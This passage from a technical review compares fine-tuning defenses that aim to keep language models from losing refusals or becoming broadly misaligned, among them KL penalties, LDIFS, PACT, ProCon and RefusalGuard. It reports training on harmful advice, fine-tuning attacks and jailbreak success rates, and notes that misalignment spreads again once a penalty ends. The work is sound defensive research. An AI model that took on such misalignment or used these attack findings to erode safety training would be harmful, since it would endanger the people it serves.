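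But this test favors LDIFS because a linear classifier directly reads the features whose changes LDIFS penalizes. A language model's refusals depend on what later layers do with a state, so a model could keep most of its state and still stop refusing.

### Two penalties against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and 32B with LoRA on four sets of bad answers that earlier studies had used to cause emergent misalignment. One set contains code with hidden security flaws. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the other three, which contain subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice in reply to innocent questions. Each run was one pass through 5,400 examples.

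They tried LDIFS and a KL penalty in separate runs, both on the training texts. Unlike the image version of LDIFS, their formula does not normalize the hidden states first.

To measure emergent misalignment, they asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training topics, each in three formats, for a total of 24 prompts. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

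A further 30 questions came from the held-out part of each dataset. The researchers wanted the rate of misaligned answers to these questions to stay high, because the bad advice stands in for whatever specialized behavior a customer is trying to teach. A good method should let the model learn that behavior without letting it spread to other kinds of questions.

The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from the 7B model, first on the general questions and then on the in-domain ones. The last column gives the results of training with a small amount of selected safe data mixed in. Before fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of the general questions.

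| Training data | No protection | LDIFS | KL penalty | Selected safe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 / 51.60 | 3.64 / 52.98 | 0.38 / 25.69 | 0.30 / 52.80 |
| Legal | 25.29 / 22.73 | 26.75 / 22.03 | 2.21 / 8.73 | 0.79 / 21.73 |
| Medical | 19.75 / 51.73 | 20.21 / 51.27 | 1.58 / 35.77 | 1.48 / 52.35 |
| Security | 26.25 / 16.83 | 24.42 / 17.70 | 2.04 / 6.57 | 1.26 / 18.23 |

LDIFS changed the general rate by less than two points on every dataset, and the rate rose on two of them. The KL penalty cut the general rate by 90 to 92%. It also kept the model coherent. After training on the legal data, 2.25% of general answers were incoherent with the KL penalty, compared with 22.67% after ordinary training.

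Each figure comes from a single run. The tables list the KL penalty on legal data twice at the same strength, with general rates of 2.21% and 2.96%, so differences of a point or so mean little. The gap between LDIFS and the KL penalty is far larger. The choice of judge doesn't seem to explain that gap either, because the ranking of methods held up when GPT-4o rescored a subset of the answers.

The KL penalty also lowered the general rate in the 32B model, from 40.83% to 5.83% on legal data and from 35.42% to 2.50% on medical data. The 32B comparison doesn't include LDIFS.

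### Was LDIFS too weak?

The appendix reports results at five strengths for each penalty, from 0.01 to 1.0. For LDIFS, the general rate on legal data stayed between 25.33% and 26.89% with no trend. The KL penalty behaved very differently. The table again gives the general rate first and the in-domain rate second.

| KL strength | Code | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 / 51.60 | 25.29 / 22.73 | 19.75 / 51.73 |
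| 0.01 | 1.08 / 52.50 | 23.50 / 22.10 | 15.38 / 53.43 |
| 0.03 | 0.54 / 50.23 | 18.38 / 19.57 | 10.25 / 52.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 / 25.69 | 2.96 / 9.20 | 1.58 / 35.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 / 7.46 | 0.04 / 0.63 | 0.00 / 6.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.04 / 5.68 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.00 / 0.79 |

Under LDIFS, the in-domain rates stayed close to those of ordinary training at every penalty strength. If the penalty had held the hidden states in place, it should have made the bad answers harder to learn, since those answers also depend on the hidden states. The most likely explanation is that the penalty was never strong enough to affect training.

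Kaczér and colleagues used an LDIFS weight of 1.0 for their main results because it was the largest value they had tried and the results hardly varied. The image experiments used 10, after a search that went up to 100, but the two scales differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. As written, the language-model formula sums over every entry of every token's state, which should make even a small weight powerful, but the code may average over the entries instead. Measuring how far the states moved at each weight would settle this. Until then, the experiment shows that LDIFS failed at these settings, but not that whole-state anchors can't work.

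### Distance in the state and distance in the output

Even with the strength set properly, the two penalties would measure different things. The final state $h$ gives token $t$ the score $h^{\top}w_t$, so if fine-tuning changes that state by $\Delta h$, the odds between two tokens $a$ and $b$ change by

$$\Delta \log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = \Delta h^{\top}(w_a - w_b)$$

Suppose $w_a - w_b$ has length 2. A change of length 2 in that direction raises the odds of $a$ over $b$ by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, which could easily turn "I cannot" into the opening of an answer. A change of the same length perpendicular to every token's vector does not affect any token's probability. The squared distance is 4 in both cases, so a whole-state penalty penalizes both changes equally.

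For small changes at the last layer, the KL penalty is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_{t \sim p_0}\big(\Delta h^{\top}w_t\big)$$

This is half the variance of the changes in the token scores, with likely tokens counting for more. The KL penalty therefore limits only changes that affect the next word, while a whole-state penalty mostly holds thousands of coordinates still, including many that matter little. This may be why a state anchor has to be very strong, and so very restrictive, before it protects a particular behavior. However, some changes in the state could have no effect on the training texts but alter the answer to a harmful request, and a KL penalty on the training texts wouldn't prevent them.

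The KL penalty also works partly because the model learns less of the bad advice in its training data. The original model gives the bad answers a low probability, so a penalty for departing from its predictions directly opposes learning them. The model then has less bad advice to generalize from. At a strength of 0.1, the in-domain rate fell by 31 to 62%, depending on the dataset.

Reduced learning can't account for all of the drop in general misalignment. On code, a strength of 0.03 cut the general misalignment rate from 4.01% to 0.54% while the in-domain rate stayed above 50%. On medical data, the same strength halved the general rate without lowering the in-domain rate. The spread of misalignment seems easier to suppress than the narrow behavior itself, at least on these two datasets. On legal data, however, no strength gave strong protection without also preventing most of the learning.

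### What a KL penalty prevents a model from learning

Kaczér and colleagues added three harmless tasks because bad advice is an odd test of learning. The first, OpSwap, is arithmetic with redefined operators. In one version, plus and times swap meanings, so $(4 + 2) \times (4 \div 2) - 2$ becomes $8 \times 2 - 2$, then $10 - 2$, and finally 8. Harder versions redefine more operators. The researchers designed the task to require answers to which the original model would assign very low probability.

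| Version | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | LDIFS | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operators | 40.82 | 37.00 | 36.00 | 48.20 |
| Plus and times swapped | 0.00 | 30.00 | 29.40 | 0.00 |
| Second redefinition | 1.00 | 34.30 | 34.90 | 1.00 |
| All four redefined | 0.00 | 37.68 | 37.69 | 0.00 |

The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers. With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the new operators and ended with the same scores as the original. It did best of all on the normal operators, where staying close to the original helps.

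Such a complete failure is surprising at a strength of only 0.1. Suppose the original model gives the correct new token a probability of one in a million and almost everything else to the old answer. If $q$ is the new token's probability after training, the combined loss for that token is

$$-\ln q + \lambda\left[q \ln\frac{q}{10^{-6}} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-10^{-6}}\right]$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the minimum is at $q \approx 0.69$, so the model should still prefer the new token. At $\lambda = 3$ the minimum falls to about 0.03. One possible explanation is that the code averages the task loss over the tokens of an answer but sums the penalty over them, which would multiply the penalty's effective strength by the number of tokens. Whatever the cause, a developer can't copy 0.1 into another training program and expect the same balance between task loss and penalty.

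The second task was question answering in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. None of the original model's answers were exact matches. The exact-match rate was 41.60% after ordinary fine-tuning, 39.45% with LDIFS and 44.55% with the KL penalty. Five repeated runs without a penalty had a standard deviation of 0.71 points. The KL penalty's gain over ordinary fine-tuning is larger than this variation, but it comes from one run.

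The penalty blocked learning in OpSwap but not in the Faroese test, although Faroese looks at least as foreign to the model as swapped operators. The difference may be in how the original model treats the correct answers. In the Faroese test, these are passages copied from a text in the prompt, so the original model may already give the right words a reasonable probability and fail mainly on the exact form of the answer. In OpSwap, it gives a high probability to a different answer. If this is right, a KL penalty interferes most when the training data contradict answers that the original model strongly favors, and much less when they add something the model lacks.

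The third test used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that score well. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3B Qwen model on 1,000 school math problems and tested it on 100 others, with three runs per setting. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with a KL penalty of strength 0.1. The difference between those two results is within the variation between runs. Accuracy was 78.3% at a strength of 0.3 and 61.3% at 1.0, which is below the starting accuracy. This comparison did not include LDIFS.

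### Matching the original on other texts

All of these penalties act on the texts that the developer wants the model to learn from, so a conflict with the task is almost built in. The method that Kaczér and colleagues prefer avoids this by leaving the training objective alone and mixing in extra examples. They take harmless questions and answers from a large public dataset, and choose those that distinguish an aligned model from misaligned ones. The score of an example is

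$$s = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}} - L_0}{L_0 + \varepsilon}$$

where $L_0$ is the original model's average loss per token on the answer, $\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops very low values of $L_0$ from dominating. A high score marks an answer that an aligned model finds natural and a misaligned one does not. To simulate an unfamiliar customer, none of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset under test.

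Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, and training on them made the model's ordinary answers less coherent, so the researchers dropped any answer with words like "sorry" or "cannot" near its beginning. Adding 5% of the remaining examples cut emergent misalignment by 94% on average in the 7B model, and the in-domain rates stayed close to those of ordinary training. Performance on OpSwap and Faroese didn't drop noticeably.

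This was the best overall compromise, but it was not the best on every measure. After legal training, the 7B model still gave incoherent answers to 15.02% of general questions, far more than under the KL penalty. With 5% of selected data, the 32B model had a general rate of 7.89% on medical data, compared with 2.50% under the KL penalty. Raising the share to 50% lowered the rate to 0.42% but required much more training.

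One variant shows how closely this approach is related to an output anchor. Here the original model writes new answers to randomly chosen harmless prompts, and the developer mixes those in. For a given prompt $x$, the expected loss on such answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(p_0) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\Vert\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p_0)$ depends only on the original model, so training can't change it. Minimizing the loss therefore minimizes a KL divergence between the original model and the one being trained. This divergence takes the two models in the opposite order from the penalty above and uses harmless prompts as the anchor inputs.

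With 5% of this data, the general rate after legal training was 2.54%, about the same as under the KL penalty on the training texts, but the in-domain rate was 23.43% instead of about 9%. On medical data the protection was weaker, with a general rate of 4.50%, and again the in-domain rate didn't fall. The KL penalty therefore seems to lower the in-domain rate largely because it is applied to the training texts, and a developer can avoid this by matching outputs on other texts.

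In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues directly compared penalties on separate texts. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to protect it. Mixing these examples into the training data did not help, and giving them extra weight protected the model but made it worse at the task. Of the methods they tested, two gave the best trade-offs between protection and task performance: a KL penalty on the same examples, and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

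The failure of plain mixing seems to conflict with the other study, where mixing in 5% randomly chosen data, a similar number of examples, cut the medical rate from 19.75% to 4.42%. Differences in the examples may explain this, since plain mixing did better when Azarbal and colleagues switched to a more varied set of safety data.

They also tried penalizing the squared change in hidden states at every layer, again computed on the separate examples. This worked less well than the KL penalty against emergent misalignment, but both were promising in another experiment, in which a 2B Gemma model was trained to find greatest common divisors. Every answer proposed by a user in the training data was right, and the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. To prevent this, the researchers used examples of an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities. Results varied widely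 over six runs, so the experiment can't rank the two penalties, but it suggests that a whole-state anchor can have some effect on a language model.

The choice of examples limited how well any method could work. In a further test, only examples correcting mistakes about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that topic. Anchoring on separate texts avoids a conflict with the task, but it may not protect the model on questions unlike those texts.

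A KL penalty can get more out of 300 examples than ordinary training because it uses the original model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, rather than just one correct token. In effect, the original model acts as a teacher throughout fine-tuning. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, provide evidence that these probabilities contain much more information. They trained student models on harmless prompts with a misaligned model as teacher. Students that matched the teacher's full probabilities became more misaligned than students that trained only on its written answers. The same method restored alignment in misaligned students when the teacher was aligned.

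### After the penalty ends

After training, an anchor's effect remains only in the model's weights, so further training can remove its protection. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) that after a KL penalty has confined misalignment to a narrow domain, a little further training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to spread.

Soligo and colleagues' explanation is that models become generally misaligned more easily than narrowly misaligned. The general solution requires a smaller change in the weights and is more stable. On this view, the penalty holds the model at a solution that training would not have reached without it, and training moves toward the easier solution once the penalty is removed. This matters more to a company that releases the weights than to one that controls every fine-tuning run on its servers, because anyone can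 continue training released weights without the penalty.

### Constraining the first tokens, or the safety tokens

A KL penalty over the whole vocabulary also restrains words that have nothing to do with safety. Researchers have tried to narrow the penalty in two ways, the older of which is varying its strength by token position. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. If the model begins with "I cannot", the rest of the refusal usually follows. They proposed a fine-tuning objective that keeps the model's predictions for these first tokens close to the original model's and constrains later ones less.

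The newer approach selects by vocabulary. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, look for the tokens on which a safety-trained model relies when it refuses. They let Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answer harmful questions, then compare its probabilities at each step with those of the pretrained model it came from, which had no safety training. A token's safety weight is the average difference:

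$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - p_{\text{pre}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. The 50 tokens with the highest weights become the safety tokens. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also "or" and a comma.

To test whether these safety tokens matter, Wang and colleagues changed their scores while a model was answering harmful requests. Raising the scores lowered the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of 50 random tokens resulted in a rate of 35.0%. Banning the safety tokens increased the rate only to 41.5%. So the tokens can cause a refusal, but in most cases the model still avoided a harmful answer without them.

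Their method, PACT, adds a KL penalty on the safety tokens alone. Let $S$ be the set of safety tokens. At each answer position, PACT multiplies the original model's probabilities by the safety weights and rescales them to sum to one over $S$:

$$q_0(v) = \frac{d(v)\,p_0(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} d(u)\,p_0(u)}, \qquad L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in S} q_0(v)\log\frac{q_0(v)}{q_\theta(v)}$$

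$T$ is the number of answer positions, and $q_\theta$ is the unweighted distribution over $S$ in the model being trained. Only the original model's distribution is weighted, so the penalty isn't zero when the two models agree. Suppose two safety tokens are equally likely in the original model and have weights of 3 and 1. Their target probabilities are then 75% and 25%, so the penalty pushes the model toward the more heavily weighted token from the first step. PACT therefore partly anchors the model to the original and partly trains it further on refusal vocabulary.

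Harmful training examples contain answers that comply with the request. Given the beginning of such an answer, even the original model becomes less likely to refuse, so its probabilities are a poor target. PACT therefore runs the original model a second time without the user's request and mixes the two sets of scores. The share given to the second run depends on how spread out the safety-token probabilities are. Under PACT's formula, this share is between about 27% and 73% at the start of an answer and shrinks later.

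Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The table gives task accuracy, then attack success rate on HarmBench, both in percent. They used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to determine which attacks succeeded.

| Model and task | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | First-token constraint | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, math | 56.56 / 7.00 | 81.65 / 94.50 | 55.95 / 80.00 | 80.89 / 29.50 |
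| Qwen2.5 7B, sentiment | 87.16 / 7.00 | 95.87 / 95.00 | 92.32 / 45.50 | 92.78 / 20.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news topics | 83.20 / 7.00 | 89.90 / 95.00 | 89.30 / 45.50 | 89.10 / 13.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, math | 73.39 / 9.50 | 75.59 / 87.00 | 77.56 / 78.50 | 75.82 / 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, math | 42.76 / 16.00 | 46.40 / 77.00 | 43.67 / 34.50 | 44.20 / 4.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B, math | 73.54 / 0.00 | 75.74 / 86.00 | 78.62 / 42.50 | 79.76 / 14.50 |

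PACT kept far more refusals than the first-token constraint in every row. On Qwen math, the first-token constraint also eliminated the gain in accuracy. PACT's losses were small by comparison, and the largest was about three points on sentiment.

Both fine-tuned Llama models refused more of these requests than the originals did, as one might expect from a penalty that pushes a model beyond the original. Such a penalty could also cause over-refusal, which accuracy on math, sentiment and news topics doesn't measure.

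Most of PACT's improvement on the news data came from correcting the target with a second run of the original model. Wang and colleagues started from a KL penalty over the full vocabulary, which gave an attack success rate of 73.0%, and changed one component at a time. Restricting the penalty to safety tokens lowered the rate to 69.0%, adding the safety weights lowered it to 51.5%, and adding the second run lowered it to 10.5%. The final version, which relies less on the second run later in the answer, had a slightly higher rate of 13.5% but better accuracy. They tried the correction only after restricting the penalty to safety tokens, so it might work just as well with the full vocabulary.

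This also helps explain why their full-vocabulary KL penalty worked badly while the one in Kaczér and colleagues' study worked well. The original model has no reason to refuse an innocent question, so its predictions remain a sensible target even when the training answer is subtly bad advice. When the request is openly harmful and the training answer complies, the original model's predictions partly follow the harmful text, which makes them a worse target.

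On this evidence, PACT helps less when the fine-tuning data are harmless. Ordinary fine-tuning on news articles with no harmful examples raised attack success on HarmBench only from 7.0% to 8.0%, so there was almost no increase to prevent. PACT lowered it to 6.0%, but accuracy was 88.6% instead of 90.9%.

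## Training experiments that protect only refusal-related components

PACT limits its output penalty to a few tokens. ProCon and RefusalGuard similarly penalize changes in hidden states only along the directions that represent refusal. If refusal and the task use different directions, this should protect refusals with little loss in task performance.

### One number for each token and layer

Du and colleagues built ProCon, short for "projection constraint", to test their guess that drift in the refusal direction weakens refusals. Before training, they compute a refusal direction $\hat{r}^{(l)}$ for every layer $l$ of the original model. They then run the original model on each training example and record how far the hidden state of every answer token $j$ extends along that direction. During fine-tuning they recompute these numbers and penalize any change:

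$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{l}\sum_{j} \big|\, \hat{r}^{(l)\top} h_{\theta,j}^{(l)} - \hat{r}^{(l)\top} h_{0,j}^{(l)} \,\big|$$

A 200-token answer in a 32-layer model gives 6,400 numbers, one per token per layer. The hidden states have 4,096 entries each, or about 26 million in total.

The directions stay fixed throughout training, even though the model's own refusal direction drifts, because updating them can make them unreliable. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which trains models while randomly removing the refusal direction, first tried updating the direction during training. The updated directions were unstable and often failed the basic test of causing refusals when added and suppressing them when removed.

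Because the penalty is not squared, it can keep a projection exactly at its original value. Suppose that value is 4 and the task pulls it toward 1 with a loss of $(z-1)^2$. With a penalty of $\alpha|z-4|$, the value settles at $1 + \alpha/2$ while $\alpha$ is below 6, and at 4 once $\alpha$ reaches 6. With a squared penalty, it would stay below 4 for any finite $\alpha$. In a real model many tokens share the same weights, so the threshold is less sharp.

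Du and colleagues tested ProCon on the mixture of reasoning problems and ordinary dialogues that had weakened refusals in all three models. The table gives the average attack success rate over six sets of harmful prompts, then accuracy on 500 reasoning questions, both in percent. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.1 / 41.6 | 5.7 / 73.6 | 18.9 / 63.4 |
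| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 / 66.0 | 71.3 / 76.6 | 69.1 / 75.0 |
| Constant penalty | 28.8 / 66.2 | 62.7 / 76.4 | 36.3 / 74.8 |
| Strong early penalty | 20.5 / 66.4 | 37.9 / 77.0 | 33.5 / 75.6 |
| Safety examples, no penalty | 35.3 / 66.8 | – | – |
| Constant penalty and safety examples | 17.0 / 66.8 | 12.5 / 76.8 | 21.2 / 75.8 |
| Strong early penalty and safety examples | 12.9 / 67.0 | 9.2 / 76.2 | 17.6 / 76.0 |

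The constant penalty roughly halved attack success in Llama-2 and Qwen2 but hardly helped Llama-3. The reason for the difference is unknown.

Accuracy stayed within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning in every row, a difference smaller than the sampling error on 500 questions. Llama-2 is the best evidence that the penalty still lets a model learn the task, because fine-tuning raised its accuracy by 24 points and the whole gain remained with the penalty. Llama-3 had only three points to gain, so its result is weak evidence.

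Du and colleagues also applied the constant penalty to the last layer alone. Attack success was 48.3% in Llama-2, 69.7% in Llama-3 and 46.1% in Qwen2, higher in each case than when the penalty covered all layers. They take this as evidence that refusal builds up gradually through the network. But the comparison is not quite even, because the penalty is a sum over layers, so at the same $\alpha$ a single layer contributes far less to the loss than all of them together.

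### A strong penalty that ends early

The constant penalty uses an $\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2, because 1 or 2 lowers attack success further but harms task performance. Since the refusal direction drifts fastest in the first epoch, Du and colleagues tried using the stronger penalty only at the start, then switching it off and running the usual ten epochs of fine-tuning.

This worked better than the constant penalty in all three models, most clearly in Llama-3. The length of the early phase needs tuning. About four epochs were enough for the Llama models, but Qwen2 needed around sixteen, which is longer than the fine-tuning itself. Du and colleagues suspect that Qwen2 had less safety training and was therefore easier to disturb, but they can't check this because its developer hasn't disclosed the details of that training.

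The extra epochs do not explain the benefit. When Du and colleagues ran ordinary fine-tuning for the same total number of epochs, it weakened refusals further and did not improve accuracy. Keeping a very light penalty after the early phase made little difference, changing attack success by between −3.2 and +2.7 points.

The protection lasted through ten epochs of training without a penalty. Attack success afterwards was 20 to 38%, compared with 61 to 71% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is surprising because Soligo and colleagues had found that a little training without a KL penalty undid what the penalty had achieved. One difference is that Du and colleagues' training data were harmless, so nothing in them directly rewarded harmful answers.

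Their explanation is that the penalty protects the model during the large weight updates that the high initial loss causes. But the model improved little on the task in the early phase, so most of the learning was still to come when the penalty ended. Perhaps the model picks up the style of the new answers in this phase, which lowers the loss without improving its reasoning. Measuring the loss and the drift when the penalty ends would help settle this.

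### What the 1,000 safety examples add

Ordinary training data contain almost no harmful requests, so ProCon normally constrains the model on harmless text alone. Du and colleagues therefore added 1,000 safety-oriented examples, about 6% of the final mixture. With these examples, the penalty covers a wider range of states, and the model also receives ordinary training on safe answers.

The study separates these effects for only one of the three models, Llama-2. The constant penalty alone reduced attack success to 47% of its level after ordinary fine-tuning, and the safety examples alone reduced it to 58%. If the two worked independently, together they would reduce it to 27% of that level, or an attack success rate of 16.6%. The measured rate was 17.0%, so each seems to reduce attack success by about the same proportion with or without the other.

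The safety examples and the constant penalty also protect against different prompts. With the safety examples alone, Llama-2's harmful score on plain AdvBench requests was 1.12 on a scale of 1 to 5, close to the original 1.03. On SAP30, a set of jailbreaks that wrap the request in a role-play, the score was 4.46, slightly worse than the 4.29 after ordinary fine-tuning. With the constant penalty, the score was 1.45 on AdvBench but only 1.17 on SAP30. So the examples taught the model to refuse requests that resemble them, while the penalty also preserved refusals of some disguised requests. The penalty helped less against PAIR, which uses a second model to rewrite the request. There the score fell only from 3.26 to 2.86.

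For Llama-3, it is much harder to separate the effects of the penalty and the safety examples. The constant penalty left attack success at 62.7%, and adding the examples brought it down to 12.5%. Without a run on the examples alone, it is unclear whether they caused nearly all of the reduction or whether the penalty became effective only in combination with them. A comparison with SWAT, which at first trains only the parts of the network that affect safety least, suggests that the choice of method mattered less once the examples were added. With the same 1,000 examples, SWAT reached 11.0% on Llama-3 and 20.9% on Qwen2, compared with 9.2% and 17.6% for ProCon's best version.

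Part of the examples' effect may also come from how Du and colleagues measure attack success. They count an attack as successful if the reply contains no phrase from a fixed list of refusal phrases. In Llama-2, adding the examples to the early penalty lowered the attack success rate from 20.5% to 12.9%, but the average harmful score, which GPT-4o assigns, rose slightly from 1.39 to 1.44. The examples may have taught the model to use standard refusal phrases in replies that were already harmless.

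The best version also worked when the model was trained on other data. After Llama-2 was trained on GSM8K, its attack success rate was 51.4% without protection, 40.6% with the safety examples, and 9.5% with both the safety examples and the early penalty. Accuracy was 32.2%, 31.8% and 32.0%, respectively. None of these experiments measured over-refusal, although Du and colleagues note that too many safety examples can cause it.

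### How much of the change lies along the refusal direction

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) helps explain why such a narrow penalty can avoid interfering with the fine-tuning task. It finds that the weight updates in a fine-tuning attack with few examples point along the refusal direction 2.1 to 2.5 times as strongly as along a random direction. Removing the refusal direction cut refusal rates from 92–99% to 2–6% in the models tested, so it clearly matters. But in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction carries on average only 1/4,096 of an update's squared length. Even if 2.5 is a ratio of lengths and has to be squared, the refusal direction would carry only about 0.15%, so a penalty on it would leave almost all of the update unconstrained.

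The same arithmetic is also a reason for caution, since the rest of the update may also do damage. In the study, steering an attacked Llama model restored its refusal rate to only 37% at the best setting, compared with 92% before the attack.

Du and colleagues also show that ProCon reduces drift, most in the deeper layers, and that the version with the fewest successful attacks has the least drift. This fits their explanation, but a method can reduce drift without aiming to. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes SafeHold, a defense for code-writing models that works on outputs. Harmful fine-tuning turned the direction for harmfulness by 54.4° on average without a defense and by 20.4° with SafeHold, which also restored 63 to 83% of the lost probability of opening with a refusal. A stable direction may therefore be partly a result of preserved refusals.

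### Penalizing edits inside the refusal subspace

Asif and Amiri protect several directions at once. Their method, RefusalGuard, leaves all the original weights frozen and trains small edits to the hidden states at chosen layers and tokens. Each edit has the form

$$\Delta(h) = R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

where $R$ is a matrix with only a few rows. The product $Rh$ reads a few numbers from the hidden state, $Wh + b$ computes new values for them, and $R^{\top}$ writes the difference back. This way of editing, known as ReFT, comes from earlier work by other researchers. RefusalGuard adds a penalty on the part of the edit that falls inside the refusal subspace, which has projection matrix $P$:

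$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_{l} \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert P^{(l)} \Delta^{(l)}(h) \big\rVert^2$$

The average runs over the edited tokens in the training data. If every row of $R$ is perpendicular to the refusal subspace, the penalty is zero no matter how large the edit is. With four refusal directions in a 4,096-dimensional state, the edit still has 4,092 dimensions to use for the task.

Unlike ProCon, RefusalGuard requires no stored values from the original model, because it compares each state only with itself before the edit. But an edit perpendicular to the refusal subspace at one layer can still change the refusal component at a later layer. The later layer's penalty misses this change because it is measured from the already altered state.

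The main experiment trained five models on ten harmful examples. The table gives the range of attack success rates over three benchmarks, then accuracy on GSM8K, all in percent. Circuit Breakers and RepBend also act on hidden states. Circuit Breakers diverts harmful states so that the answer breaks off, and RepBend pushes the states for safe and unsafe behavior apart.

| Model | LoRA | Circuit Breakers | RepBend | RefusalGuard | GSM8K, LoRA | GSM8K, RefusalGuard |
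|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 71–78 | 30–35 | 17–21 | 2–7 | 65.6 | 55.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68–74 | 25–30 | 13–18 | 1–3 | 70.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72–79 | 23–28 | 12–16 | 1–3 | 72.5 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69–75 | 22–27 | 11–15 | 1–2 | 76.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70–76 | 20–25 | 9–13 | 1–2 | 78.0 | 69.0 |

RefusalGuard had the lowest attack success rate on every model and benchmark. It also had the lowest GSM8K accuracy, 9 to 10 points below LoRA. On OpenOrca, a set of general instructions, it scored about 6 points below LoRA.

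The comparison with LoRA changes both the penalty and the way of training. When Asif and Amiri varied the penalty's strength in a separate experiment, attack success fell from 41% without a penalty to 7% at the highest strength. The penalty clearly matters, but 41% is already well below LoRA's 69 to 75%, so some of the advantage over LoRA probably comes from training small edits instead of weights. No strength in that experiment brought the rate down to the 1 or 2% in the main results, so the two experiments must differ in their settings or test prompts.

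The loss on GSM8K looks like damage to an ability the model already had, since the ten training examples contained no mathematics for it to learn. The penalty may not be the main cause, because even the highest strength lowered general task performance by only 3.2 points. The edits themselves could account for much of the rest of the loss. Comparing GSM8K scores for the original model and for unpenalized edits would test this explanation.

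### Near-total refusal beside high harm ratings

Asif and Amiri also had a judge rate each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and these ratings are inconsistent with the near-total refusal. The table gives the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B, then the share of replies with a top harm rating, both in percent.

| Benchmark | LoRA | RepBend | RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 70.5 / 67.0 | 12.0 / 28.0 | 0.9 / 21.0 |
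| DirectHarm4 | 69.0 / 65.5 | 10.5 / 26.5 | 2.0 / 33.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 75.0 / 69.0 | 14.5 / 29.0 | 1.8 / 23.0 |

With LoRA, the refusal rate and the harm ratings roughly agree. With RefusalGuard, the model refused 99% of the AdvBench requests, yet 21% of its replies received the top harm rating. The judge evidently gave nearly every reply either a 1 or a 5, because the reported average is 1.85, and it would be $1 + 4 \times 0.21 = 1.84$ if 21% of replies scored 5 and the rest scored 1. Mildly harmful remarks inside refusals therefore can't explain the mismatch.

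Asif and Amiri do not explain the mismatch. Some replies may open with a refusal or a warning and then provide the harmful content anyway. A test that looks for refusal phrases would count these as refusals, but a judge that reads the whole reply would not. This explanation fits the awareness score, since every reply from the RefusalGuard model showed recognition that the request was harmful. Alternatively, the judge may sometimes have rated the request instead of the reply. If so, the original model's refusals should receive top ratings about as often, but Asif and Amiri do not report those ratings. Reading a sample of the replies would show which explanation is right.

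How RefusalGuard compares with its rivals depends on the measure. It does far better than RepBend on attack success rate. On the share of replies given the top harm rating, it does somewhat better on AdvBench and JailbreakBench but worse on DirectHarm4, and the same pattern appears in Gemma 2 9B. RefusalGuard still cut that share from 67% to 21% on AdvBench and from 65.5% to 33% on DirectHarm4.

### RefusalGuard after harmless training

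An appendix reports results for training on harmless data, which is closer to what most developers do. The table again gives the range of attack success rates over the three benchmarks. Accuracy is on the task the model trained on.

| Model and training data | Attacks, LoRA | Attacks, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 39–46 | 5–7 | 78.0 | 74.3 |
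| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 34–39 | 4–5 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA (medical questions) | 33–38 | 4–5 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenOrca | 35–40 | 5–6 | 82.7 | 80.4 |

Here the penalty lowered accuracy by only about 2 points on Llama and 4 on Gemma. This is a better test of whether a model can learn under the penalty, because there was a real task to learn. But without the original models' accuracy, one can't calculate what share of the improvement remained.

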